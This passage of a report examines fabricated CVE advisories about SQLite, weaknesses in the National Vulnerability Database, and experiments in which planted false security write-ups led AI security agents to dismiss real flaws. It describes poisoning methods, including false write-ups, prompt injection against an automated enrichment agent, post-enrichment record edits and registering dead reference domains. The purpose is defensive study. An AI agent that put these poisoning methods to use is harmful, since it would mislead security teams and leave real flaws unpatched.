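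Others reached the same conclusion. Khartskhaev also checked the newer code that CVE-2026-51296 seemed to describe and found that the function returns immediately each time it frees memory, so it cannot use that memory again. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300* reports that the company's analysis found its products unaffected. According to the blogger Vivian Voss, in *Six Bugs That Never Existed*, SQLite's website now lists all six as unreproducible and apparently hallucinated by AI.

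Berger's argument that AI wrote the advisories rests partly on GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written and, like other such detectors, makes mistakes. The invented functions and line numbers are better evidence because chatbots often make such errors, but a careless or dishonest person could make them too.

### The other 49 advisories and the one real bug

JFrog published detailed reasoning for only six records. Berger also reports an audit of all 55 advisories, which found that 54 were completely fabricated and one described a real bug with unverified details. For the other 49 advisories, only these totals are available. The checks by Hipp, SUSE and Khartskhaev are consistent with the totals, but none covered the full set.

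SC Media's *Bogus SQLite vulnerabilities highlight flaws in CVE pipeline* wrongly implies that the other 49 all concerned LibRaw and ESP32-audioI2S. CVE-2026-51291, CVE-2026-51294 and CVE-2026-51298 are also about SQLite.

The first of those three came with an invented disclosure and patch history. Wiz's *CVE-2026-51291* notes the rejection but still repeats the claim that SQLite's developers received the report in April 2026 and fixed the flaw in version 3.41.1 on 2 May 2026, even though SQLite had released the later version 3.42.0 in May 2023.

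Berger never identifies the real bug. A likely candidate is CVE-2026-51235, which links to the same GitHub account and describes a buffer overflow in LibRaw, meaning that the program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51235* rates the flaw as important and says an attacker could exploit it by tricking someone into opening a specially made image. It lists version 9 of Red Hat's Linux system as affected and older versions as safe.

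MITRE rejected this record along with the others, stating that further investigation had shown it was not a security issue. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51235 (GCVE-0-2026-51235)* (2026) shows that Red Hat nevertheless released a fix on 6 August and more on 31 August. AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux also released fixes, but these were based on Red Hat's and so add little independent confirmation.

If Red Hat is right, the clean-up wrongly rejected a record of a real flaw, and an agent that skips rejected records would leave that flaw unpatched. While a false alarm mostly wastes time, a mistaken rejection like this could expose a system to attack.

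### Why the records got in

MITRE's form does not verify the submitter's identity, and it lets the submitter propose a severity score as well as a description. Coopersmith writes that MITRE and most other CNAs "operate on the honor system" when they assign numbers for software they did not make. They trust the requester to have checked the claim, often because they lack the money, software or technical details to do so themselves.

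SQLite's developers could most easily have checked the records, but Hipp says MITRE did not try to contact them. On SQLite's forum, a participant called nyan argued that MITRE was acting here as an ordinary CNA and was therefore responsible for the accuracy of the records and for contacting the supplier. Another participant compared MITRE to a librarian who files reports without vetting them. Nyan's account fits the CVE Program's rules better, but the librarian comparison better describes what MITRE did in this case.

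None of the later steps required anyone to reproduce the flaw either. Berger describes the NVD as a former safety net whose staff validated records by hand until NIST cut back in early 2024, but this may overstate what they did. According to the NVD's own page, staff base severity ratings on publicly available information, which for a new record may be little more than the submitter's advisory.

Berger points out in The Next Web that inventing a convincing flaw now takes almost no effort, while checking one takes as much work as ever. Someone still has to read the source, build the right version and run the test. Removing a false record also takes effort, and Hipp complained that MITRE demands validation for a removal but not for a submission. He credited the rejection to pressure from organisations other than SQLite.

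### Projects that control their own records

A project can take over this work by becoming a CNA for its own software, so that requests for CVE numbers go to people who know the code. The curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer program, became a CNA in 2024, and a participant on the forum suggested that SQLite do the same.

Hipp looked at the instructions and declined. "Yikes, that's a lot of process," he wrote, adding that he didn't want to deal with "the CVE bureaucracy" as well. Voss says that three people maintain SQLite. A participant who had worked near a CNA team recalled that getting certified was a chore but the work afterwards was light.

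If SQLite's developers had been the CNA, they would very likely have stopped the SQLite records. That would not have helped LibRaw or ESP32-audioI2S, and small volunteer projects have even less time for paperwork.

This remedy also gives more power to the maintainer, who may have reasons to play down a flaw. SQLite's developers argue on their CVE page that almost all the bugs reported this way are not true vulnerabilities, because an attacker would first need to be able to run arbitrary database commands or supply a malicious database file. That is reasonable for most programs that use SQLite, but the developers name Chrome and Safari as exceptions because both let unknown websites run such commands. A browser's security team might therefore want records that SQLite's developers would refuse to publish.

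A malicious maintainer would also have more power. If XZ Utils had been its own CNA, Jia Tan might have had a say over reports about the backdoor.

### Earlier bogus records

Disputes over false or inflated records predate this episode. SQLite's page dismisses a 2021 record, CVE-2021-45346, as misinformation. People can share other examples on the GitHub page *Got a bogus CVE?*.

One of the best-known cases is CVE-2020-19909, a record about curl. If a user set an extremely long delay before retrying a failed transfer, curl miscalculated and waited for less time than requested. The developers fixed this in 2019 as an ordinary bug. In August 2023, a CVE record appeared that described the bug as a security flaw, and the NVD rated it 9.8. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publicly objected that it had no security impact. The NVD later lowered the score to 3.3, and the record stayed in the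 list, marked as disputed.

The curl record exaggerated a real bug that the project had already fixed, whereas the six audited SQLite records described flaws that never existed. The NVD itself gave the curl bug its severity score of 9.8, months before NIST cut back its reviews. More staff might shorten the backlog, but a reviewer who relies on the submitter's description can still give a harmless bug a critical score.

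### Motive and the risk to AI agents

Nobody has shown that the person behind the account intended to poison AI agents, or even to deceive anyone. SQLite's page describes a more ordinary motive, the prestige and sometimes money that people gain from the number and severity of the CVEs they report.

Careless use of a chatbot could also explain the records. Khartskhaev noticed that the line numbers in CVE-2026-51296 matched the newest SQLite code, not the version named in the report. The author may have given a chatbot the current code and then attached the wrong version number. A forger trying to fool experts would probably have avoided such an obvious mistake. The intent behind these unvetted submissions is therefore unknown, and nothing published so far justifies calling them upstream poisoning.

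Like The Next Web, Berger warns that AI agents may try to fix these nonexistent flaws. No public report describes an agent changing code, or taking any other harmful action, because of these records.

Automated systems did process the fabricated records. EPSS, a statistical model that estimates how likely criminals are to exploit a flaw within 30 days, gave CVE-2026-51302 a probability of about 0.5%. That figure is low, but EPSS has no way to mark a flaw as nonexistent. In the only documented use of a language model on these records, SUSE used Claude, which correctly identified fakes.

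An agent with access to the source code could easily have exposed CVE-2026-51302, CVE-2026-51297 and CVE-2026-51296 by checking whether the named function exists in the named version and whether the file is long enough to contain the cited lines. To expose CVE-2026-51303, it would have had to compare two releases to see that the claimed fix was missing. If a forger used real functions, correct line numbers and a plausible history, the agent would have to work out whether the flaw could occur, as JFrog's researchers did. A four-day waiting period would also have avoided CVE-2026-51302, since other people were checking it in the meantime.

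## Errors and unchecked entries in the National Vulnerability Database

A new CVE record may contain little more than a description and a link. The National Vulnerability Database copies it automatically within about an hour. NIST's contract analysts then enrich the record by collecting references and adding the severity score, weakness type and list of affected products, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

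Automated tools depend most on the product list, which uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard naming scheme for hardware and software whose dictionary NIST maintains. A vulnerability scanner takes an inventory of an organisation's software and looks for records with matching names and version ranges. If a record has no product list, a scanner that relies on CPE will miss the flaw, even if the description names the product. An agent can read the description, but it has to work out which installed programs the text refers to.

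CISA also wrote these product lists for a few months in 2024 but stopped that December, partly because the lists took so long to write. That left NIST as the only federal source. Other databases fill some of the gap. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) describes OSV, which ties each flaw directly to the name and versions of a software package. This works well for open-source libraries but not for commercial routers.

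If NIST hasn't enriched an entry, an agent also has no severity score from NIST and must rely on the submitter's rating or CISA's, if either exists. Gaps in the NVD also spread to other databases. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) found that 99.3% of GitHub's security advisories refer to the NVD.

### How NIST fell behind

The analysts generally kept up with new records until NIST's enrichment contract lapsed in February 2024 and the work almost stopped. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor could not take part in the renewal, because a larger company had bought it and the contract was reserved for small businesses. CISA, which had supplied about half of the NVD's funding the year before, also stopped paying. The Record's *NIST to limit work on CVE entries as submissions surge* (2026) reports that 90% of submissions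 went without enrichment during the crisis.

NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The inspectors calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. Instead, the backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than twice that by the end of 2025.

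The backlog grew even though analysts were working faster. NIST (2026) reports that its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions had risen 263% since 2020, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 48,171 new CVE records for 2025 and quotes a forecast of 70,135 for 2026.

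Urgent records were often late as well. The inspectors checked 226 entries from CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using, and found that NIST took longer than one working day to enrich 34% of them. The inspectors set the one-day limit themselves, but US civilian agencies have only two weeks to fix these flaws.

The NVD's public dashboard has not been a reliable guide to the backlog. Two of its status counts were wrong from at least March to July 2025. NIST says it has since corrected the dashboard, but in April 2026 it moved all backlogged records from before 1 March into a category called "Not Scheduled". A smaller backlog on the dashboard today therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone has checked more records, and the end-2025 figure of 27,000 is the last that is easy to compare with earlier counts.

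### The April 2026 rules

NIST gave up the goal of enriching everything on 15 April 2026.

| Decision | Earlier policy | Since 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which records to enrich | All of them | Flaws that attackers already use, and flaws in critical software or software the federal government uses |
| When to give a severity score | Always, even if the submitter had given one | Not routinely if the submitter has given one |
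| When to reanalyse an enriched record | After any modification | Only if NIST knows of a change that materially affects its own data |

Users can email NIST to request any of these services, and NIST may still override a score that is clearly wrong. NIST concedes that the rules may miss some high-impact flaws.

The new priorities are sensible for a small team, and they keep analysts on the records that an attacker might most want to falsify. A false record outside those priorities is now more likely to reach agents as the submitter wrote it. Analysts never tested whether a flaw existed during enrichment, as the fabricated SQLite records showed, but they did read the record and look at its references.

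The reanalysis rule could also help an attacker make an in-place modification. Someone with a CNA's login could wait until NIST had enriched a record and then change the CNA's part of it. NIST's earlier analysis would remain beside the new text, and a reader might assume that NIST had approved both. CVE records have a public change history, so an outsider could notice the edit, but NIST no longer promises to review every change.

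The inspectors had recommended that NIST do less scoring, which they estimated would free up about $800,000 over two years. NIST replied that submitters may give biased scores and that its analysts provide an independent check. The inspectors answered that NIST had provided no evidence of such bias. They also classed about $200,000 of NIST's spending as waste because it went to enrichment that CISA also did.

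Some duplication is worthwhile for an agent that needs a second opinion. However, the opinions from NIST and CISA were less independent than they looked, because both agencies used the same contractor and worked from public information.

### How often the records are wrong

No single error rate covers the whole database. Researchers have measured particular fields, and the results vary with what they count as an error.

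The best recent evidence on the accuracy of the NVD's affected versions comes from code history. In *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from the newest tenth of the NVD's records of fixes, as of April 2025, and kept 557 fixes to programs written in C or C++. For each fix, three of the researchers traced the code back to the change that introduced the flaw. They then compared the first vulnerable version with the first version listed as affected in the NVD.

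The NVD's list began too early in 85% of the cases compared, once by 9,765 days, or almost 27 years. The comparison covered roughly 400 of the 557 fixes because it left out cases where the team's software had failed to find the right change. The team reported 16 errors to the NVD, which confirmed and corrected all of them.

Most of these errors probably do little harm. An analyst who knows only which version fixed a flaw may cautiously list every earlier version as vulnerable, and some users will then install an update they didn't need. An attacker would gain more if the NVD listed a vulnerable version as safe. The 85% figure doesn't indicate how often that happens.

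Severity scores are even less consistent. A CVSS score is calculated from eight components, such as whether the attacker has to log in first and whether a victim has to click on something. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had three of its cybersecurity specialists score a random sample of 72 records, with two scoring each record independently. The pairs completed 69 records and agreed on all eight components for only eight of them, or 12%. An AI model was about as inconsistent. Requiring agreement on all eight components is a strict test, since two people can disagree on one and still arrive at similar scores. NIST pointed out that its own analysts train for several months and double-check every score.

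Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, also found differences in a much larger comparison of 44,180 records that both the NVD and a CNA had scored by January 2025. For 73% of the CNAs, the median record differed from the NVD's version in at least one component. The final scores differed for 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 records in their statistical analysis.

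The NVD's own ratings were also inconsistent. Zhang and her co-authors found 159 groups of Microsoft records in which every record had the same description, weakness type and product. The NVD had given different ratings within 62 of these groups, and Microsoft had done so within 75. Some of the differences may be correct, because companies reuse stock descriptions for different flaws.

Many disagreements between organisations are not mistakes either. A company whose version of Linux turns on extra protection by default can reasonably rate a flaw as less severe. In other cases, the CNA knows something it hasn't published, or the NVD scored faulty data that the CNA had sent to the CVE system. The researchers also consulted two analysts who had exploited a well-known flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers. The analysts concluded that an attacker would need administrator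 rights inside the container. None of the four published ratings that the researchers compared included this requirement.

Disagreement seems to have fallen sharply since January 2025. By a looser measure, the share of CNAs whose median record differed from the NVD's dropped from 48% to 16%. But this measure counts a missing NIST score as agreement with the CNA, and NIST began leaving existing scores alone in June 2025, so some of the improvement probably reflects having fewer NIST scores to compare. The researchers credit better descriptions, and the share of descriptions with ten words or fewer did fall from over 20% to 2.4%.

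An NVD record's description can also name different versions from its product list. An agent that reads the description and a scanner that reads the product list can then reach opposite conclusions about whether the same computer is vulnerable. *VulCPE* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Dong and colleagues that found significant inconsistencies between the versions in CVE descriptions and those in NVD entries. *Never Emitted* (2026), a study of GitHub's vulnerability records, cites a broader quality assessment, *Cleaning the NVD*, by Anwar and colleagues (2022).

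### Why ordinary errors hide planted ones

Suppose that 960 of 48,000 records contain honest errors and attackers have planted another 10. Suppose also that a checking program flags 90% of the wrong records, whatever their origin, and 1% of the correct ones. These numbers are invented, except for the 48,000, which is close to the number of new CVE records in 2025.

| Type of record | Number | Flagged |
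|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47,030 | 470 |
| Honestly wrong | 960 | 864 |
| Planted | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 48,000 | 1,343 |

This would be a good tool for correcting the database, since 873 of the 1,343 flags (65%) point to records that are wrong. But only nine flags, about one in 149, point to planted records, so it would be poor at catching attackers. A curator who fixed each flagged error without asking how it got there would remove nine of the ten planted records and might never learn that there had been an attack.

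The result depends heavily on how many records contain honest errors. If 9,600 records had them instead of 960, only about one flag in 1,000 would point to a planted record. If the curator cut the original 960 to 480, about one flag in 102 would. Better routine checking therefore makes attacks easier to find, even if nobody is looking for them.

The illustration also optimistically assumes that the program catches planted errors as easily as accidental ones. An attacker could test a false record against any public checker and rewrite it until it passed. Investigators would need other evidence to separate the nine planted records from the rest, such as several suspicious edits from one account or a run of errors that all make the same company's products look safe.

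### NIST's request for ideas

On 12 August 2026 NIST published a formal request for ideas on modernising the NVD for AI. The request contained 30 questions, according to Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026). NIST asked which tasks AI could take over, which should stay under human review, and how anyone could audit the results (TechInformed, *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*). It also asked whether the current product names and severity scores are good enough for AI systems to use (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026).

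NIST had already started building AI tools for the NVD. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help with enrichment, which NIST plans to release on GitHub. The *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) advertised a talk on 17 September about early results from an AI agent workflow at the NVD.

Some proposals go well beyond automation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a joint response with the Software Safety Institute, calls for four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system. GCVE (2026), an alternative system for publishing vulnerability records, had argued in April that enrichment by one central body was reaching its limits and that many organisations should share the work. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026), published two months before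 the request, put more weight on coordination between agencies and on regaining users' trust.

If several organizations shared the work of enrichment, no single one could stop it by letting a contract lapse. Sharing would also create more write paths, so an agent would need some way to decide whose additions to trust.

SecurityBrief UK quotes a commentator, Swarnam, who wants records to include signals that change over time, such as how much confidence a record deserves. At present, a flaw that somebody has reproduced and one that rests on a single unverified report can both have a score of 9.8 and look equally certain. A confidence signal could let an agent treat them differently.

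The comment period closed on 13 October, and NIST does not appear to have announced any decisions based on the responses.

### Whether automated enrichment would add a check

The answer depends on what the automated system examines. If it reads only the submitted description, it would have the same weakness as a human reviewer who does so, but it would more quickly turn a false description into a severity score and product list under NIST's name.

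Programs that work from descriptions can also learn the habits of whoever scored their training examples. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt one that predicts CVSS components and tested it on scores from different CNAs. On records from the security company Wordfence, its accuracy in predicting whether an attack requires action by the victim was about 40% lower than the published result.

Qi and colleagues found something similar with language models. They tested LLMBisect, which asks a model to identify the change that introduced a flaw. It was right 66% of the time on a set of Linux fixes, but only 37% of the time on the recent NVD cases. The notes attached to the Linux fixes named the change and explained it, so the model could read the answer there. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-5-mini, the model tested. Still, a system like this is a weak check on text that an attacker wrote,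 because it does best when the text contains the answer.

A system that examines the code is more promising. The team's own program, D-SZZ, uses the fix and the project's history and doesn't need the description. In tests on two open-source programs, the network tool tcpdump and the text editor Vim, it found 95% and 92% of the affected versions, and at least 94% of the versions it listed were actually affected. It could catch a record that marks a vulnerable version as safe, but it needs public code and a genuine fix, so it can't help with most commercial products or with unfixed flaws.

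Automation would also change the pattern of errors. Human analysts make scattered mistakes, but a single model could make the same mistake in every record of a certain kind, and an attacker who discovered this could exploit it repeatedly. Since submissions come from strangers, an attacker could also try prompt injection. If the enrichment agent can publish without review, a successful injection would put the attacker's text into the NVD under NIST's name.

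NIST could limit this risk by letting the agent draft entries but not publish them, and by recording what evidence it used for each field. Human approval is a safeguard only if reviewers have time to check the agent's work and reject it. Spending ten minutes on each of 70,000 records a year would take more than 11,000 hours, or about six people working full time. That is feasible for the NVD's staff, which The Record puts at 21, but ten minutes isn't enough to reproduce a flaw.

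NIST is also developing a console that would let software companies add products to the CPE dictionary themselves. Outsiders now have to email their requests, which an analyst processes by hand, so the console should save analysts a lot of time. It could also let someone with a stolen company login add a misleading name for a product. If an enrichment system then used that name, scanners might miss the product even though every statement about the flaw was true.

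## An experiment with false write-ups and AI security agents

No public report describes an AI agent acting on the fabricated SQLite records, so evidence of how agents respond to false security information has to come from experiments. For *Poisoned Playbooks* (June 2026), Juho Park, Hyunmin Choi and Kevin Nam wrote false accounts of software flaws, showed them to AI security agents, and recorded whether the agents changed their plans.

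The accounts imitated write-ups, the informal reports in which security researchers explain how they found or exploited a flaw. Analysts rely on write-ups to learn about new vulnerabilities, when the software's maker may not have published much.

PoisonedRAG and most later experiments scored a system's answers to factual questions. A security agent also acts on what it reads, for instance by trying to break into a test system. If it relies on a false write-up, it may give up on an attack that would have worked, and a company using the agent to test its own software could conclude that a real vulnerability is harmless.

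### How the experiment worked

The imagined attacker can publish text on sites such as GitHub but has no access to the agent, its search program or the system it is testing. Each write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to produce and read like ordinary guidance, but centered on a false claim, typically about outside software the agent had no copy of.

The agent searched a private collection of 8,651 security write-ups by keyword and by similarity. It worked on 11 practice challenges, which are small programs with deliberate flaws for people to exploit. The challenges came from Dreamhack, a site whose users mostly write in Korean, so few English write-ups could contradict a false one. The team also used 11 real vulnerabilities with CVE numbers.

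Most of the tests used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and the newer Opus 4.6. The team repeated some tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

The main measure was the poison adoption rate, the share of runs in which the agent's strategy depended on a claim that appeared only in the false write-up. A run in which the agent mentioned the claim but didn't rely on it would not count.

### Giving the agent the text, and making it search

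In the simplest runs, the team gave the agent the false write-up together with the challenge's files. These runs tested whether the agent would believe the write-up, but not whether it would find it on its own. Across the 11 challenges, both generations of Claude accepted some of the false claims, only the older one accepted others, and both rejected the rest.

The team then compared different companies' models on selected challenges under "information monopoly," its term for when an agent has no competing source on the disputed point. GPT-5.3 and Gemini each accepted the false claim in all nine challenges they attempted, and Claude accepted it in all five it attempted. In four of the nine, the agents dismissed a real flaw. In three, they pursued a route that did not exist or did not work, and in two, they identified the right kind of flaw but reasoned incorrectly about how to exploit it.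 These 100% acceptance rates apply only to the selected challenges, since Claude had rejected some false claims in earlier runs.

In the end-to-end runs, the agent had to find the write-up through its own search and could use its tools on the challenge. The false write-up ranked at or near the top of the search results in the runs where the attack succeeded. When the attack failed, the agent had often found the write-up and rejected it.

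These runs were still easier for the attacker than a real attack would be, because the team withheld correct write-ups from the collection "when needed" to create an information monopoly. Someone who posts a false article on GitHub can't usually remove the accurate ones. The paper also gives no overall adoption rate for the end-to-end runs, so they show that the attack can still work when the agent has to search the collection, but not how often it would.

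Two challenges show how much the available evidence mattered. In dh-47, the false claim was about the log in which SQLite records changes. Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini all accepted it in the comparison of models, but the agent in the end-to-end run rejected it after finding local code that contradicted it. In dh-75, the false claim was about how a standard Linux library interprets unusual network addresses. Nothing in the challenge's files addressed this, and the agent accepted the claim in the end-to-end run too.

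### Eleven real vulnerabilities

The results for the real vulnerabilities, all from Opus 4.6, were much tidier.

| Vulnerabilities | Software | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three well-documented ones | Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | 0% for each |
| Seven from after the model's training data ended | React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, WSUS, OpenSSL, Apache Tika | 100% for each |
| One more from after the training data ended | Redis | 0% |

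Each of the 11 false claims described a protection that supposedly blocked the attack, so an agent that believed it might treat a dangerous flaw as unexploitable. The severity of the flaw made no visible difference to whether a false claim was accepted. The Log4j and React flaws both have the maximum severity score of 10.0, but Opus 4.6 rejected the false claim about Log4j and accepted the one about React.

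An earlier model had accepted the claim about Redis, a widely used database. Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specific details of how Redis restricts the scripts users run inside it.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the agent was given these 11 write-ups directly or had to search for them. It also doesn't report the number of runs for each vulnerability, so a rate of 100% could come from many attempts or just one.

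### Three levels of claim

The team argues that an agent rejects a false claim when it can refute the claim independently. The team's scheme, the Verification Boundary, sorts claims by the evidence available to the agent: the files and other material in front of it (S) and what the model already knows (K).

A claim is at level 1, code-verifiable, if S is enough to confirm or refute it. The SQLite claim in dh-47 fits this level in the end-to-end run, where the agent had local code that contradicted it. The team reports almost no adoption at this level.

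A claim is at level 2, knowledge-verifiable, if S does not establish whether it is true but K allows a reliable judgement. The Redis claim is an example. Results at this level depend on the model.

All other claims are level 3, runtime-dependent. To check one, the agent would need information about outside software or running conditions that is not in its files or memory. The claim about network addresses in dh-75 is an example. The team reports that all the tested models accepted nearly every claim of this kind.

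The same false sentence can therefore be at different levels for different agents. A better-trained model knows more, which can move a claim from level 3 to level 2, as happened with Redis. But training doesn't give the agent new files, so the team expects many level 3 claims to remain a problem as models improve.

### How well the levels explain the results

For the real vulnerabilities, the team assigned the levels partly based on which claims the agent had adopted. The Redis claim is at level 2 because Opus 4.6 rejected it. If Opus 4.6 had accepted it, the team would presumably have put it at level 3 with the other seven. The levels therefore match the results perfectly partly because the team used the results to assign them. A proper test would require assigning the levels before running any agent.

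The practice challenges have a similar problem. The paper lists dh-47 as a runtime-dependent case when it tests defences, but elsewhere uses it to show how local code can refute a claim. Both descriptions can be right if the agent had different evidence in the two experiments. In that case, predicting what an agent will do requires knowing not only the claim but also which files the agent will have and whether it will open them.

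A fairer comparison ignores the levels and sorts the vulnerabilities only into well-documented and recent ones. Opus 4.6 rejected four of the 11 false claims, including all three about well-documented flaws. There are 330 ways to choose four cases out of 11, and eight of those include all three well-documented ones. If the rejections had fallen at random, the chance of this result would have been:

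8 ÷ 330 ≈ 0.024

That is about 2.4%, which suggests that the difference between old and recent flaws is real. The calculation can't correct for the researchers choosing the cases and writing the false claims themselves. The 100% adoption rate for recent flaws is also a very rough estimate. If agents accepted such claims only 65% of the time, they would still accept all seven in about one in 20 such experiments.

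The comparison also supports a simpler explanation than the three levels, which is that models resist false claims about subjects their training data covers well. The false claims about Log4j and Spring, like the one about Tika, concerned the behaviour of running software. The main difference was how much material about each flaw was in the model's training data.

The name "runtime-dependent" may also make some claims sound harder to check than they are. None of the agents tried to find out the exact version of the software or test how it behaved. React, n8n, OpenSSL and Tika have public source code, which an agent with internet access could have downloaded and read. SharePoint, WSUS and Oracle's product are proprietary, so the agent would have needed a running copy. So for at least four of the seven accepted claims, level 3 may partly describe what these agents failed to try. The team acknowledges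 that agents with better testing tools might check some of these claims successfully.

Live testing can also give false results. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5, on finding flaws in a practice web shop while a program altered some of the shop's responses. In one task, the program made every successful use of certain well-known attack patterns look like a failure. The agents took a median of 14 extra actions, many of them repetitions. No model produced a properly supported report of the flaw, although a request written differently would have revealed it. In another task, the program altered only one response, and 44 of the 45 runs in which an agent obtained the key evidence ended in a supported report.

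An attacker who publishes a false write-up doesn't control the target's responses, so live tests should work better against false write-ups than they did in the first of those tasks. The agent still has to choose a test that could prove the write-up wrong, rather than repeat one that failed.

Level 1 claims may be less safe than the team's results imply. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code with different surrounding information, such as the author's reputation or the result of an earlier scan. This information influenced the verdicts of all eight models, even though the evidence was always in the code. In a simulated code review system, a forged scan report and flattering details about the author made a model miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously found. Flaws that required reasoning about the code's meaning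 were more affected than those with an obvious pattern.

An official record that lists a program as unaffected resembles a clean scan report. An agent that reads the record first might examine the code less critically, even if the code could show that the record is wrong.

### Telling the agent to check

Verification prompts were the most successful defence in *Poisoned Playbooks*. They tell the agent to separate the claims it can check against the available material from those it can't, before acting on any of them. In five challenges where the adoption rate had been 100%, the prompts reduced it to 0% in four and to about 0% in the fifth, dh-75. The agents labelled the false claims as unverified and went back to working from the source code.

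This is a large effect for an easy change, but the agents could check the source code. If an agent has no better evidence, the prompt can make it more cautious but can't supply the right answer. The team reports no results for verification prompts on the seven recent vulnerabilities, where good evidence was scarcest.

The test also doesn't measure whether the prompts keep agents from using accurate write-ups. A true claim about how a Linux library handles addresses would be just as hard to check as the false one, so an agent following the instructions would probably set it aside too. Measuring this would have required running the same prompts with accurate write-ups and counting how many challenges the agents solved. An adoption rate of 0% doesn't show that the agent found the real flaw.

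Not all protective prompts work. Shahriar and colleagues told models to disregard information other than the code, and their attack still succeeded. The instructions in *Poisoned Playbooks* were more specific, which may have helped, but five challenges are too few to show that they would work elsewhere.

Other instructions can make an agent easier to mislead. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, gave models outdated advice from official sources and counted how often it overturned answers the models had got right without it. When the prompt just included the advice, it overturned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the advice if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 75% and 66%.

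An operator might well give an agent that second instruction, since operators usually connect agents to official sources to replace outdated knowledge. The instruction works well when the source is right. In the same experiments, models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials.

### Comparing sources

*Poisoned Playbooks* also tested a defence in which agents retrieved several write-ups and compared them. Agents adopted the false text substantially less often when the collection included correct write-ups, though the paper gives no figures. The defence failed when the collection contained no correct write-ups, because the agent had nothing accurate to compare with the false text.

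The team mentions that an attacker could also publish several false write-ups that agree with one another, but did not test this. A related experiment suggests that agreement alone is weak protection. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave small language models the verdicts of four programs that detect attacks in network traffic, and made some of the programs report the same wrong answer. The models' accuracy fell to 50–72% with one program corrupted, mostly because they declined to give a verdict, and to at most 13% with three corrupted.

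Zhang then added a check that compared the raw traffic with known examples and did not rely on the four programs. With this check, accuracy was 84–88% even when three programs were wrong. But when Zhang introduced errors into the check itself, those errors carried over into the final verdicts.

Databases that copied one false CVE record are like Zhang's corrupted detectors. The program's source code, or a test on a running copy, is equivalent to the raw traffic.

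Following the links inside a record may not help either. In the forum discussion that Hipp started about the fake SQLite records, a participant called nyan reported that MITRE's records had for years contained invented reference links, some to websites that didn't exist and others to unrelated ones. Nyan believed that MITRE had added these links and said that MITRE had corrected only the ones nyan pointed out. If nobody owns the domain in such a link, an attacker could register it and post false confirmation there for an agent to find.

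The team says that restricting agents to established, trusted sources is often the strongest practical defence. An agent loses little from this when researching an old flaw, such as the one in Log4j, but those sources may not contain much yet about a new flaw, so the agent misses the early information that makes it useful.

### From public write-ups to official records

No published study appears to have repeated the *Poisoned Playbooks* experiment on models from late 2026, or to have tested security agents with falsified official advisories. SUSE's check of the fake SQLite records with Claude comes closest to the second test, but Hipp gives no method or counts for it. Several of those records also made level 1 claims, which anyone with the code could refute.

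Newer models would probably reject more of the original false claims, if only because their training data cover the 2025 vulnerabilities, so a higher rejection rate would be weak evidence of better judgement. A fair repetition would use vulnerabilities disclosed after the new models' training data ended. It should also vary the style of the false texts. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five ways of misleading eight models with a single document, and none was the most effective on every model.

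The runs in which the team handed over the text most closely resemble an agent looking up a CVE number, since search results don't compete in either case. The team sometimes had to withhold documents to create the information monopoly, but such a monopoly is normal for a new vulnerability, because early articles about it may simply repeat its official record.

However, getting a false claim into an official record is usually harder than posting a write-up. The adoption rates apply only once the false text is in place, so they don't measure how likely an attacker is to get it there.

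A CVE record is also much shorter than a write-up, which leaves little room to argue for a false claim. Ahmed and colleagues' experiments suggest that a short statement can still mislead a model. Their outdated documents gave little more than a date and a recommended approach, yet GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given a single one. Models resisted better on software questions, where the four models tested across all the subjects abandoned 17–35% of their correct answers even when told to follow the document. The models were answering questions without code to inspect, and the advice they received had once been true.

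Whether an agent could catch a false list of affected versions would depend on the product. For an open-source library, the agent can compare the list with the code, so the claim is at level 1. For a commercial router whose code is secret, such a claim is at level 3 unless the agent has a router to test.

An official name would probably make a false claim more persuasive. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting statements about fictional people, places and things, attributed to invented sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse the preference. These were older open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect in a security agent is unknown. If the pattern holds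 for security agents, a false official record would be more persuasive both because of its publisher's standing and because many databases copy it.

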